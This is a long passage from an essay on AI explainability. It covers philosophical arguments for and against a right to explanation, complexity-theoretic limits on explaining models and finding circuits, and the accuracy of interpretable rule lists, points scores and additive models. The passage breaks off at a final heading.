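Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the idea that people in institutions they can't avoid need to have a say in the rules, adapt their behaviour to them and get mistakes corrected, which she calls informed self-advocacy. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to evaluate teachers, and its results were used in deciding whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why, and without an explanation they could neither improve their scores nor show that the scores were wrong.

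Vredenburgh doesn't think people are owed every step. She uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's three kinds of transparency: knowing the general rules that connect inputs to outputs, how the code carries out those rules, and what happened when the program ran on one case. Only the first is essential to the right she defends. That right also includes the reasons for the rules, information about what tends to produce the results they reward, and free expert help.

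Her example is an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker might earn $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The program would assign her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including 13 in which she earned nothing, so it could wrongly flag her as overpaid. Once she knows the method, she can dispute the debt even without seeing the calculation for her own case.

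That program had a simple rule to disclose. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates it, which is the kind of explanation Rudin distrusts. Vredenburgh accepts that some imitations will be too inaccurate to help. She would then rule out an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to comply, if the stakes are high and the process distributes harms or entitlements, such as punishments or welfare. She would tolerate rougher explanations for benefits such as jobs, provided they leave applicants equally well placed to compete.

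Vredenburgh's ban is narrower than Rudin's because it allows a network that people can explain well enough, but broader because it applies even when there is no equally accurate alternative. Her argument is also more open to disagreement about values, and *No right to an explanation* denies that such a right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

### Proven treatments with unknown mechanisms

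In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London objected that medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. He argued that choosing a readable system over an opaque one that misses fewer tumours would harm patients.

One reply is that not knowing how the body works is different from not knowing how a model works. Rudin makes a similar distinction between explaining a model and explaining the world. A doctor in 1950 couldn't explain how aspirin worked, but she could state her rule for prescribing it, and a colleague could object that the patient had a stomach ulcer. A doctor who passes on a network's recommendation may not be able to explain either the disease or the rule that produced the recommendation.

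Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies on London's own terms. He argues that patients care about the final decision, which a person usually makes after seeing the model's output. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those with a system that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate.

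These results show that a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee good decisions, but they leave open whether readable steps would. Buijsman acknowledges that common kinds of explanation have mostly done little to improve people's performance in experiments. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. His evidence therefore supports testing doctors and software together, much as drug trials test a drug in patients and not only in a test tube.

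London's argument is most convincing where predictions can later be checked. A biopsy can show whether a network was right about a tumour. But if a parole board keeps a man in prison because of his score, nobody will learn whether he would have reoffended if released, so the board has less evidence of accuracy to justify using a score it cannot explain.

### Meeting the aims directly

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people can often achieve the aims of interpretability in other ways. According to Buijsman, she considers three such aims. The first is to justify relying on an output, and a reliable system provides that justification. The second is to prevent discrimination, which users can detect in the pattern of results. The third is to reconcile the output with their own judgment, for which she thinks users only need to know which inputs the model considered.

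Her case is strong on discrimination across groups. Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and passes 600 from one and 420 from the other. The second group's pass rate is 70% of the first's. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring, so they would have grounds to investigate without examining the model's parameters.

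A single rejected applicant, however, doesn't have the other 1,999 results. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who was turned down for several low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have done the same, because people who learn of a bad score often don't know what it is meant to measure or whether it is a fair basis for rejecting them. A regulator could still use Krishnan's methods to help such people, but applicants couldn't use them alone.

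Her third answer looks weaker. Buijsman points to experiments in which people saw how much each input counted towards an output but didn't use the system any better. If that information didn't help them, a bare list of inputs probably won't either.

### Decisions, processes and human brains

Scott Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), argued that the decision needs explaining rather than the process that produced it. A surgeon who removes a tumour can justify the operation with the biopsy, even if an opaque program first flagged the shadow on the scan. Robbins's "catch" is that an organisation that already knows which reasons would be acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

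The first point works when the justification is independent of the model. Otherwise, a bank could refuse an applicant because of her postcode and then pick a respectable reason from her file, since most files contain one. The American credit rules guard against this by requiring lenders to give the reasons they actually used. Buijsman concludes that people can use opaque AI to support an important decision if they can explain the decision without referring to the AI, but that they should avoid systems whose output is more or less the decision itself. By this standard, a benefits officer could probably use a program that finds relevant documents, but should not use one that prints "refuse".

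The objection is less persuasive. A lender may know that late payments and debts are acceptable reasons without knowing how much weight each deserves. It can learn the weights from data and still produce a points sheet that anyone can read.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that it is a double standard to accept stated reasons from people but require algorithms to reveal their inner workings. People don't meet that requirement. The reasons a judge gives for a sentence, or a loan officer gives for refusing a loan, don't reveal what happened in that person's brain, and they may not even be the real reasons.

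Judges aren't asked for a record of their neural activity, which is a good objection to demanding that every operation of a model be visible or that someone follow the whole computation. But it is still reasonable to demand reasons for a decision. Buijsman notes that people explain themselves imperfectly, but that others can assess those explanations and decide whether they agree. They can't do this when a model gives only a score.

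Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because algorithms are easier to explain. Other reasons also support a stricter standard. A court may be able to replace a network with a readable scoresheet, but it can't find a judge whose brain is readable. A flaw in a widely used model also affects every court that uses it, while a judge's quirks affect only her own cases. But an auditor can run a network thousands of times and change one fact each time, which nobody can do with a judge. A stricter standard might therefore require more testing, and require readability only where a readable model is a realistic option.

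### Readable rules without good reasons

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, separates two complaints about models. Readable steps solve the first, that people can't see the rule a model follows, but people who can see the rule may still not understand why anyone would adopt it.

Rudin's best-known example illustrates the second. It is a rule list that a computer produced from Florida data, and it predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Anyone can apply it in seconds. It also predicts that a man of 20 with no criminal record will be arrested, but not a woman of the same age and record, or the same man once he turns 21. The rule doesn't show whether his age and sex are fair grounds for keeping him in jail.

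Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to document why they built a model as they did, so that others could judge those choices. Vredenburgh's demand for the reasons behind a rule has the same purpose. Readable steps would still help critics. The rule is so short that a critic can easily see how it treats men of 20 and object. A network might treat young men in the same way, but a critic would first have to discover that it did.

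Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), questioned whether seeing how a system works is enough to hold it accountable, since someone may see exactly how it works and have no power to change it. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a case study of COMPAS, describes how a judge who is free to ignore a score can still feel pressure to follow it. She can cite a high score as a scientific justification for following it, but if she departs from it, she has to justify herself and may be blamed if things go wrong. A readable score wouldn't remove that pressure. The case study proposes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how often judges give in to it. The paper still supports glass-box models for such decisions, combined with real opportunities to contest the decisions.

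Vredenburgh largely agrees with Ananny and Crawford. She says that an explanation of why someone lost a benefit can't help them get the decision reversed if there is no appeals process. But an appeals process is also of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

### What is owed to whom

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "accountability" as a single relationship. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact. A person can learn who is responsible, or how the system performed in tests, without seeing the model's steps.

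| Who | What they must be able to do | What they are owed | Reading of "every step" this needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | Correct errors, adapt, appeal | The general rule and why it exists, the data and factors that decided the case, expert help | The second, for the decisive factors only |
| Operator, such as a judge or doctor | Know when to depart from the output | The inputs and their weights, what the model leaves out, known failures | The second, and the third if the model is a short score |
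| Court | Test whether the stated reasons are the real ones | Evidence that experts from both sides can examine | The first for experts, and the second for cross-examination |
| Regulator | Find patterns of error and unfairness | Results across many cases, design records, access for testing | Often none, though the first helps |

Operators have the strongest case for needing a model they can understand as a whole. A judge who uses a risk score has to combine it with facts that the score leaves out. Garrett and Rudin cite a New Mexico checklist that scores the risk of new criminal activity out of 13 points. It gives 3 points for a pending charge and 1 for a previous felony conviction, but none for the seriousness of the current offence, which many judges would expect to count most. A judge who can see the whole checklist knows that she has to consider the seriousness of the offence separately,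 but one who sees only the total may assume that the score already includes it.

The public also has a claim to an explanation when a government uses a model to exercise power. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about such power and challenge it, according to MINT Lab's summary in *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. A public register and a plain statement of the rules would help them do so, but a full list of the model's operations would help very few citizens. An expert witness might still need that list, so a government that publishes only the register and the rules should also make the list available to the court.

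## Mathematical limits on explaining a model exactly

Much of the dispute over readable steps depends on whether a complex model has a short, accurate explanation and whether anyone could find it. Mathematics can answer part of this question. Most conceivable rules have no short exact description, finding the best explanation of a neural network can take too long to be feasible, and several explanations can fit the same network equally well. But these results concern all possible models or the worst cases, so they may not apply to the particular model a bank or hospital uses, which was trained on real data.

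### Most rules have no short description

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision based on the answers to some yes-or-no questions. Two questions have four possible sets of answers. A rule assigns yes or no to each set, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. Twenty questions have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sets of answers, and therefore $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible rules.

Now suppose an explanation has to fit into 8,000 bits, which is about 1,000 characters, or one long paragraph. There are $2^{8000}$ such texts, and each can describe at most one rule exactly. The share of rules that have an exact explanation of this length is therefore at most

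$$\frac{2^{8000}}{2^{1{,}048{,}576}} = 2^{-1{,}040{,}576}$$

Written as a decimal, that share has more than 313,000 zeros after the point. Including shorter texts only doubles it. In general, at most $2^{k+1} - 1$ rules have a description of $k$ bits or fewer (Rao, 2025, *The Limits of AI Explainability*). The same limit applies to explanations in English, logic or computer code, because it depends only on the number of possible texts.

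Approximation doesn't help with a typical rule either. A standard probability bound shows that for almost all of these rules, no 8,000-bit text gives the right answer for even 56% of the rows, when tossing a coin would get about 50%. Rao states a similar theorem for explanations nearly as long as the whole table, claiming that they must be wrong on at least a quarter of the rows. That can't be right, because an explanation that stored three quarters of the table exactly and answered "no" for the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth of the rows. Rao's proof does work for texts of up to about 189,000 bits, which is much longer than a paragraph.

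Trained models, however, are not random rules. The rule "approve if at least 12 of the 20 answers are yes" has a table of more than a million rows, but it can be explained in one sentence. Points scores for 20 yes-or-no questions, with any points and any pass mark, produce fewer than $2^{400}$ different rules, so 400 bits are enough to identify any one of them. More generally, a random rule is impossible to learn from examples, because the rows already seen contain no information about the others. A model that predicts new cases well must have found some regularity.

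There is some direct evidence of such regularities in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes behaviours that researchers have broken down into small circuits, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, and concludes that networks are "not arbitrary black boxes". However, its best examples are narrow tasks, and a real regularity can still be too complex to explain in a paragraph.

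A billion-parameter network with 16 bits per parameter takes 16 billion bits to write down. That is about two billion characters, though far fewer than a table of its outputs for every possible text would need. The counting argument rules out a general promise that developers can explain any model exactly in a paragraph, by any method. It leaves open whether this particular network has a much shorter exact description.

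### The cost of finding a reason

Even if a short explanation exists, someone has to find it. Computer scientists have studied this problem for one kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other inputs are.

The lender in the first section, for example, requires a score of 50 points, with at most 30 for late payments, 25 for debts and 20 for the age of accounts.

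- An applicant with two late payments gets 0 points for them. Even with the best debts and accounts she could reach only 45, so her late payments alone are a sufficient reason for the refusal.
- An applicant approved with 15 + 25 + 10 = 50 points needs all three inputs. If any one of them were unknown, her total might fall below 50.
- An applicant with the full 75 points has two sufficient reasons of two inputs each. Late payments and debts give her 55 points, and late payments and account age give her exactly 50. Debts and account age give only 45, so they are not enough.

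A sufficient reason is minimal if, after dropping any input from it, the remaining inputs would no longer guarantee the decision. It is minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer inputs. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both low debts and a steady job. An applicant with all three has two minimal reasons, but the guarantor alone is the minimum one.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how much computation it takes, in the worst case, to answer questions about a single decision. It covers linear models, neural networks and decision diagrams (like decision trees, but with branches that can rejoin), all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

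| Question about one decision | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| If only these inputs are known, how many possible cases get a yes? | Hard (#P-complete) | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) |

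A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the hard problems, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it, and the comparisons assume it.

The smallest sufficient reason for a linear model's decision is easy to find because each input contributes separately. A program can sort the inputs by how strongly they support the decision, then add them one at a time until the remaining inputs can no longer reverse it. A decision diagram has no such ordering, so a program may have to try a huge number of combinations. A neural network has the same problem, and even checking one combination is hard. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, fixing 50 of them leaves $2^{50}$ cases, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take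 about 36 years.

The first row of the table matters if a lender explains a refusal by describing a change that would have reversed it, as European law seems to allow. The lender can easily test any one change, but finding the smallest change that would have got the applicant the loan may be an NP-complete problem. It would be safer for the lender to say "this change would have been enough" than "you needed at least this change".

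The results mostly support the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. They don't show whether linear models or decision diagrams are easier to interpret, because each is easier for one of the questions. The exception for linear models, counting the cases that get a yes, is less serious than it looks. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can efficiently approximate this count, or compute it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are on most points sheets. Neither method works for neural networks in general.

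They also found evidence that a network's depth affects how hard it is to explain. For a restricted class of networks, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, assuming that a certain hierarchy of problems doesn't collapse. The ordinary categories in the table are too coarse to show this difference, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers.

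If the standard assumptions hold, no program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for every decision of every network. A program may still do this for most of the networks that people train, or find a reason slightly longer than necessary. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for the properties that make a model hard to interpret in practice, instead of focusing on the worst case. They also don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. A computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model with 10,000 inputs, but if that reason contained 4,000 of them, no applicant could use it.

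### One decision or the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that whether one decision is easier to explain than a whole model depends on the model and the question. They define a global sufficient reason as a set of inputs that is enough to determine the output in every case. For the lender's score, this set contains all three inputs, because each one affects the score of at least one applicant.

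Finding the smallest set of inputs is fast for one decision of a linear model but coNP-complete for the model as a whole. For example, a scoring sheet might have a pass mark of 50, one question worth 1 point, and other questions whose points are all multiples of 5. The 1-point question never matters, because an applicant with 45 points from the other questions fails with or without it, and one with 50 passes either way. Establishing that an input never matters requires knowing which totals the other inputs can produce, which is hard to work out when there are many finely graded weights. If the points are small whole numbers, a computer can list the possible totals quickly.

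For decision diagrams and neural networks, explaining the whole model is easier than explaining one decision. A global sufficient reason is a set of input features that is enough to determine every decision the model makes. Finding the smallest such set is fast for decision diagrams. For neural networks it is coNP-complete, which is still hard, but probably easier than the $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem of explaining one decision. This is because a model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons.

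For example, suppose a rule approves anyone who passes at least 10 of 20 checks, and an applicant passes all 20. Any 10 of her passes are enough to guarantee approval, but 9 are not, so she has 184,756 minimal reasons, the number of ways to choose 10 checks from 20. They are equally short and all true, so a lender that has to give her one needs another basis for choosing. The global reason is unique, but it consists of all 20 checks and contains nothing specific to her case.

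The global reason is more useful to a regulator. If an applicant's sex is an input but isn't in the set, the network never uses it directly, although other inputs could still act as proxies for it. A program can find the set by starting with all the inputs and testing whether it can remove each one. With 100 inputs, this takes 100 runs of a neural network verifier. Each run may be slow, but the program doesn't have to search through $2^{100}$ sets. The same procedure finds a minimal reason for one decision, though not necessarily the smallest one.

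Both definitions are so strict that they can make explanations longer than necessary. A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones. If the lender considered only combinations that could occur, the explanation might need fewer inputs. The lender would then have to specify which combinations those are, and the explanation's accuracy would depend on that judgment.

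### The cost of finding circuits

A sufficient reason identifies inputs but doesn't describe what happens inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain those internal processes, often by looking for circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) start from the hypothesis that networks might perform tasks using small circuits, and study how much computation it takes to find them.

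Explaining a network exactly is hard even for a researcher who can read every parameter and switch off any unit. A network with 1,000 units has $2^{1000}$ possible subsets of units, far too many to test one by one. In the conference talk *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported a proof that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even if researchers overcome all the other obstacles. They also reported that settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty.

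Even checking a circuit can be hard if it has to be right for every input, however simple it is. Barceló and colleagues prove that neural networks can imitate any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Suppose someone proposes the simplest possible account of such a network, that it always answers no. To confirm this, a checker has to establish that no combination of inputs makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

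Researchers avoid much of this computation by accepting a circuit that works well, usually on a sample of inputs, without proving that it is the smallest. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. Going from 100 places to 200 would therefore take about four times as much computation, which is manageable. The formula describes the computation needed to produce a circuit and doesn't guarantee that the circuit is complete.

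Completeness is a problem in practice too. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may find a real pathway behind a behaviour but miss others that contribute to it. They also note that most current methods explain how a model produces a single token, and that summarising the computation behind a longer answer remains difficult. Separate circuits for each token of a 200-token answer would still not explain why the model gave that answer.

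The proofs therefore rule out an efficient method that finds the best circuit in every network. Researchers may still find useful circuits in particular networks, and they have worked out some small trained networks in considerable detail. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer what its circuit analysis found, but shouldn't assume that even a thorough search would find everything.

### Several accounts of one network

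Even if one account passes the tests, a different account may pass them too. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence doesn't single out one answer.

Suppose a small network flags a loan contract if exactly one of two spouses has signed it. One internal unit, P, switches on when at least one spouse has signed. Another, Q, switches on when both have. The network flags the contract when P is on and Q is off.

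| Signatures | P | Q | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | no |
| First spouse only | on | off | yes |
| Second spouse only | on | off | yes |
| Both | on | on | no |

One researcher says the last step checks whether P is on and Q is off. Another says it checks whether P and Q differ. Both accounts are right for all four possible contracts, but they describe different computations. They differ only when P is off and Q is on, a combination that no contract produces. A researcher who can set the units by hand could create that combination and see which account is correct. Such interventions are one reason access to a network's internals is valuable.

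The location of the computation can also be ambiguous. Training might produce a second pair of units that computes the same thing as P and Q, so that either pair alone is enough to produce the flag. Two researchers could then each find a different pair, and each would have a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour but is only part of the mechanism. Switching off the first pair would not stop the flagging.

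Researchers look for mechanisms in two main ways. They either find a part of the network that carries most of the information from input to output and then work out what it does, or start with a possible algorithm and look for a part that matches it. Work on small networks has found several incompatible accounts that fit the same network, so the problem isn't confined to invented examples. It also seems to occur in large networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that different ways of analysing circuits can give several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a large language model. In large models it is harder to tell whether the network is really ambiguous or some of the methods are inaccurate.

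This is a problem for anyone who wants to present a circuit in court as *the* explanation of a decision, because one expert could truthfully say that the account passed every test, and the other side's expert could say the same about a rival account. Still, the court may not have to choose between them. If the dispute is about whether a lender's network used postcodes, and every account that fits shows that it did, the differences between the accounts don't matter. An auditor would do well to look for rival accounts and report what they have in common, particularly when the decision affects someone's rights.

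### Rao's argument about regulation

Rao tries to turn limits of this kind into a theorem about governance. He takes his measure of complexity from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a model $f$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as $f$ for every input. An explanation is a simpler program $g$ that approximates $f$, and Rao counts it as interpretable if $K(g)$ is below some limit that represents human cognitive capacity.

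If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, it would be a program for $f$, so $f$ could not be more complex than $g$. Any explanation with $K(g) < K(f)$ must therefore be wrong for at least one input. This result follows almost directly from the definition of $K$, and it formalizes Rudin's point that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary.

Rao concludes from this that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. A regulator would have to limit model complexity, tolerate some error, or give up on human understanding. The conclusion is much stronger than the step before it, and the argument for it has several weak points.

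Rao's theorem judges an explanation by its worst error over all inputs. For example, a model might follow the rule "approve if at least 12 of 20 answers are yes" except for one arbitrary combination of answers. Giving that rule as the explanation would be wrong for one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, which most people would call negligible. By Rao's measure the explanation fails completely, because one wrong yes-or-no output is already the largest possible error. His bound depends only on how far apart the possible outputs are, although he says that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows. If a model reports prices to the nearest cent, the theorem guarantees only an error of one cent on some input, however complex the model is.

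The measure of complexity also fits human understanding badly, because a short program can be very hard to follow. A trained network, for example, can also be described by its training code, its data and the random numbers used in training. If that description were shorter than the list of parameters, $K(f)$ would be lower, but nobody would understand the network any better. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) criticizes standard complexity measures more generally, because they assume unlimited computing capacity and therefore model humans poorly. Rao himself lists finding measures closer to human cognition as future work. A regulator also couldn't use $K(f)$ to decide which models are too complex, because no general method can calculate it.

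Rao's claim that explanations grow exponentially with the number of inputs is also too general. He divides the space of inputs into a grid and stores one output for each cell. With ten divisions per input, three inputs need 1,000 cells and 20 inputs need $10^{20}$. Some functions may have no much smaller explanation. But a weighted sum of 20 inputs changes just as smoothly and needs only 20 weights and a starting value, so the exponential growth can't apply to every smooth function. Rao uses the result to argue that accurate explanations of credit models with many inputs would be computationally intractable, even though some real credit scores are little more than weighted sums. He also shows that explanations are much smaller if the data vary in only a few ways. For data with 1,000 inputs that lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

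The theorem is about explaining a whole model, while the binding duties to give reasons are mostly about single decisions, which Rao accepts can be much simpler to explain. If an extra \$100 of debt never changes a model's estimate of the chance of repayment by more than one percentage point, a single number describes the estimate to within one percentage point for anyone whose debts are within \$100 of the applicant's and who is otherwise the same. Rao's proof that such local explanations stay short over wider ranges is incomplete because it doesn't count the bits needed to store the different outputs, but his claim holds for small changes.

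Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contradict itself by requiring both accurate systems and outputs that users can interpret. But the article requires "sufficient" transparency, and doesn't require a short explanation to reproduce the model exactly. Rao's argument does count against a law requiring "full explainability" of every model, however complex, in a form a person could understand. His practical advice is sensible even without the theorem: regulators should specify how much error an explanation may contain, for which cases and for what purpose, and set stricter limits where the risks are higher.

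Rao suggests that regulators might restrict how complex a model can be where the risks are highest, which is close to Rudin's proposal. Rao's theorem doesn't show that this restriction would make decisions less accurate. A simple model can't copy a complex one exactly, but it may predict who repays a loan just as well, because some of what the complex model has learned may be noise.

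## Accuracy tests of models built to be readable

Requiring readable models for important decisions would have few drawbacks if they predicted as well as complex ones. Researchers have compared the two mostly on data in tables, where each row is a case and each column is a named input. Readable models lose little or no accuracy on many of these data sets but lose more on others, and the newest neural networks for tables have widened the gap. The loss also depends on how readable the model has to be.

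### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top until one applies. The three-rule list that predicts arrests in Florida is an example. Older programs built lists and decision trees greedily. They added whichever condition helped most at each point and then removed conditions that didn't help, without looking for the best combination overall. Rudin warns that such programs might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS, the program that produced the Florida list, instead searches for the list with the lowest value of

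$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty added to a list's error rate for each rule, so whoever sets it decides how much accuracy to give up for brevity. A lower total is better. Suppose three rules misclassify 34% of cases and ten rules misclassify 31%. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the short list totals 0.37 and the long list 0.41, so the short list is better. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, the totals are 0.343 and 0.320, so the long list is better.

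The possible lists are far too numerous to test one by one, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate large groups of them at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Similar programs find optimal sparse trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared optimal trees with ordinary greedy trees on 79 yes-or-no data sets. The optimal trees were much smaller and very slightly less accurate, and they took about 100 times as long to train.

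Nobody has established exactly how long a rule list can get before it becomes unreadable. Rudin cites a classic estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* capped its trees at six questions deep, which still allows 64 endpoints. A clerk can easily follow one case through 30 rules, but the thirtieth rule covers only people whom the first 29 missed. To know whom it affects, a reader has to keep 29 exceptions in mind. A list probably stops being readable as a whole at around ten rules, or sooner if each rule has several conditions. Models that weight many rules and add them up are harder still to read, as *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) points out, because the reader can't stop at the first rule that applies.

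### Points scores

People have drawn up points scores by hand for about a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole that gave men points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. A program called RiskSLIM now learns such scores from data. One of its scores predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It adds a point each for two or more prior arrests, a longer arrest record, an arrest under a local ordinance and being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for anyone aged 40 or over.

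| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man of 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 points and has a predicted risk of 73.1%. If he were 25, he would score 1 point, with a predicted risk of 50%. The risks follow the formula $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$, where $s$ is the score, but a parole officer can look them up in the table without using the formula.

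RiskSLIM chooses a whole-number weight from −10 to 10 for each input and adds a penalty for each input it uses. With 20 inputs, there are $21^{20}$ possible scoring sheets, or about $2.8 \times 10^{26}$. According to Rudin, the program can find the best sheet or one close to it within a few minutes if the number of inputs is moderate. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is simpler but tends to make the score less accurate.

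### Additive models

An additive model adds up one table or curve per input, like the InterpretML model in the first section. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, and with optional tables $f_{ij}$ for pairs of inputs, its formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left side is the log-odds, a scale on which zero means a 50% chance.

Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment from a starting value of 1.0 (the numbers are invented). An applicant's single late payment adds −0.6, her debts at 28% of income add 0.5, her four-year-old accounts add 0.1, and a pair table for late payments and debts adds 0.2. The total is 1.2, so her chance of repaying is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or 77%. With two late payments, the late-payment table gives −1.5 and the pair table gives 0, so the total falls to 0.1 and the chance to 52%. The second late payment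 lowers the total by 1.1, but a reader who looked only at the late-payment table would miss the 0.2 that came from the pair table.

The InterpretML model, called the explainable boosting machine, learns its tables with very small decision trees. The program fits a tree to one input, adds a small fraction of that tree's correction to the model, and moves on to the next input. After thousands of rounds, it combines all the trees for each input into one table. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes other additive models that use a separate neural network to learn each curve. Amsterdam used an explainable boosting machine to screen welfare applications.

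Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and pair tables in these models are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. If a curve shows risk rising at age 41, falling at 43 and rising again at 44, a doctor can read every value without being able to say whether the pattern makes sense. Koike restricts each pair table to a simple hill shape. On six benchmark data sets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pair tables, and came close to those with them. It may therefore be possible to make additive models much easier to check with little loss of accuracy.

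### Rearrest, credit and pneumonia

Rudin reports that the Florida rule list and the proprietary COMPAS score have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on data from Broward County. This is good evidence that courts don't need a secret score. It is weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

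Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared three models in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), using records of about 7,000 defendants from the same county. A linear model with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, predicted recidivism correctly about 67% of the time. COMPAS and a nonlinear model with seven inputs were each right about 65% of the time, so the extra complexity did not improve accuracy.

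In 2018 the credit-score company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, black boxes and interpretable models performed equally well on FICO's data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. She helped build that model, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

The best-known medical example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues. They predicted deaths among about 14,000 pneumonia patients and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. Their additive model with pair tables reached 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

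The additive model also gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, often in intensive care. A hospital using the model to decide whom to send home could have discharged patients who needed that care. Test accuracy couldn't reveal the problem because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same aggressive treatment. But doctors could see it in the table for asthma, which a developer could correct or remove.

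Reading a model helps catch a misleading pattern only if someone recognises the pattern as suspicious. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but another misleading pattern might look plausible to them. A readable model lets experts use knowledge that isn't in the data, but it doesn't show which of its patterns are caused by treatment.

### What the broad benchmarks found

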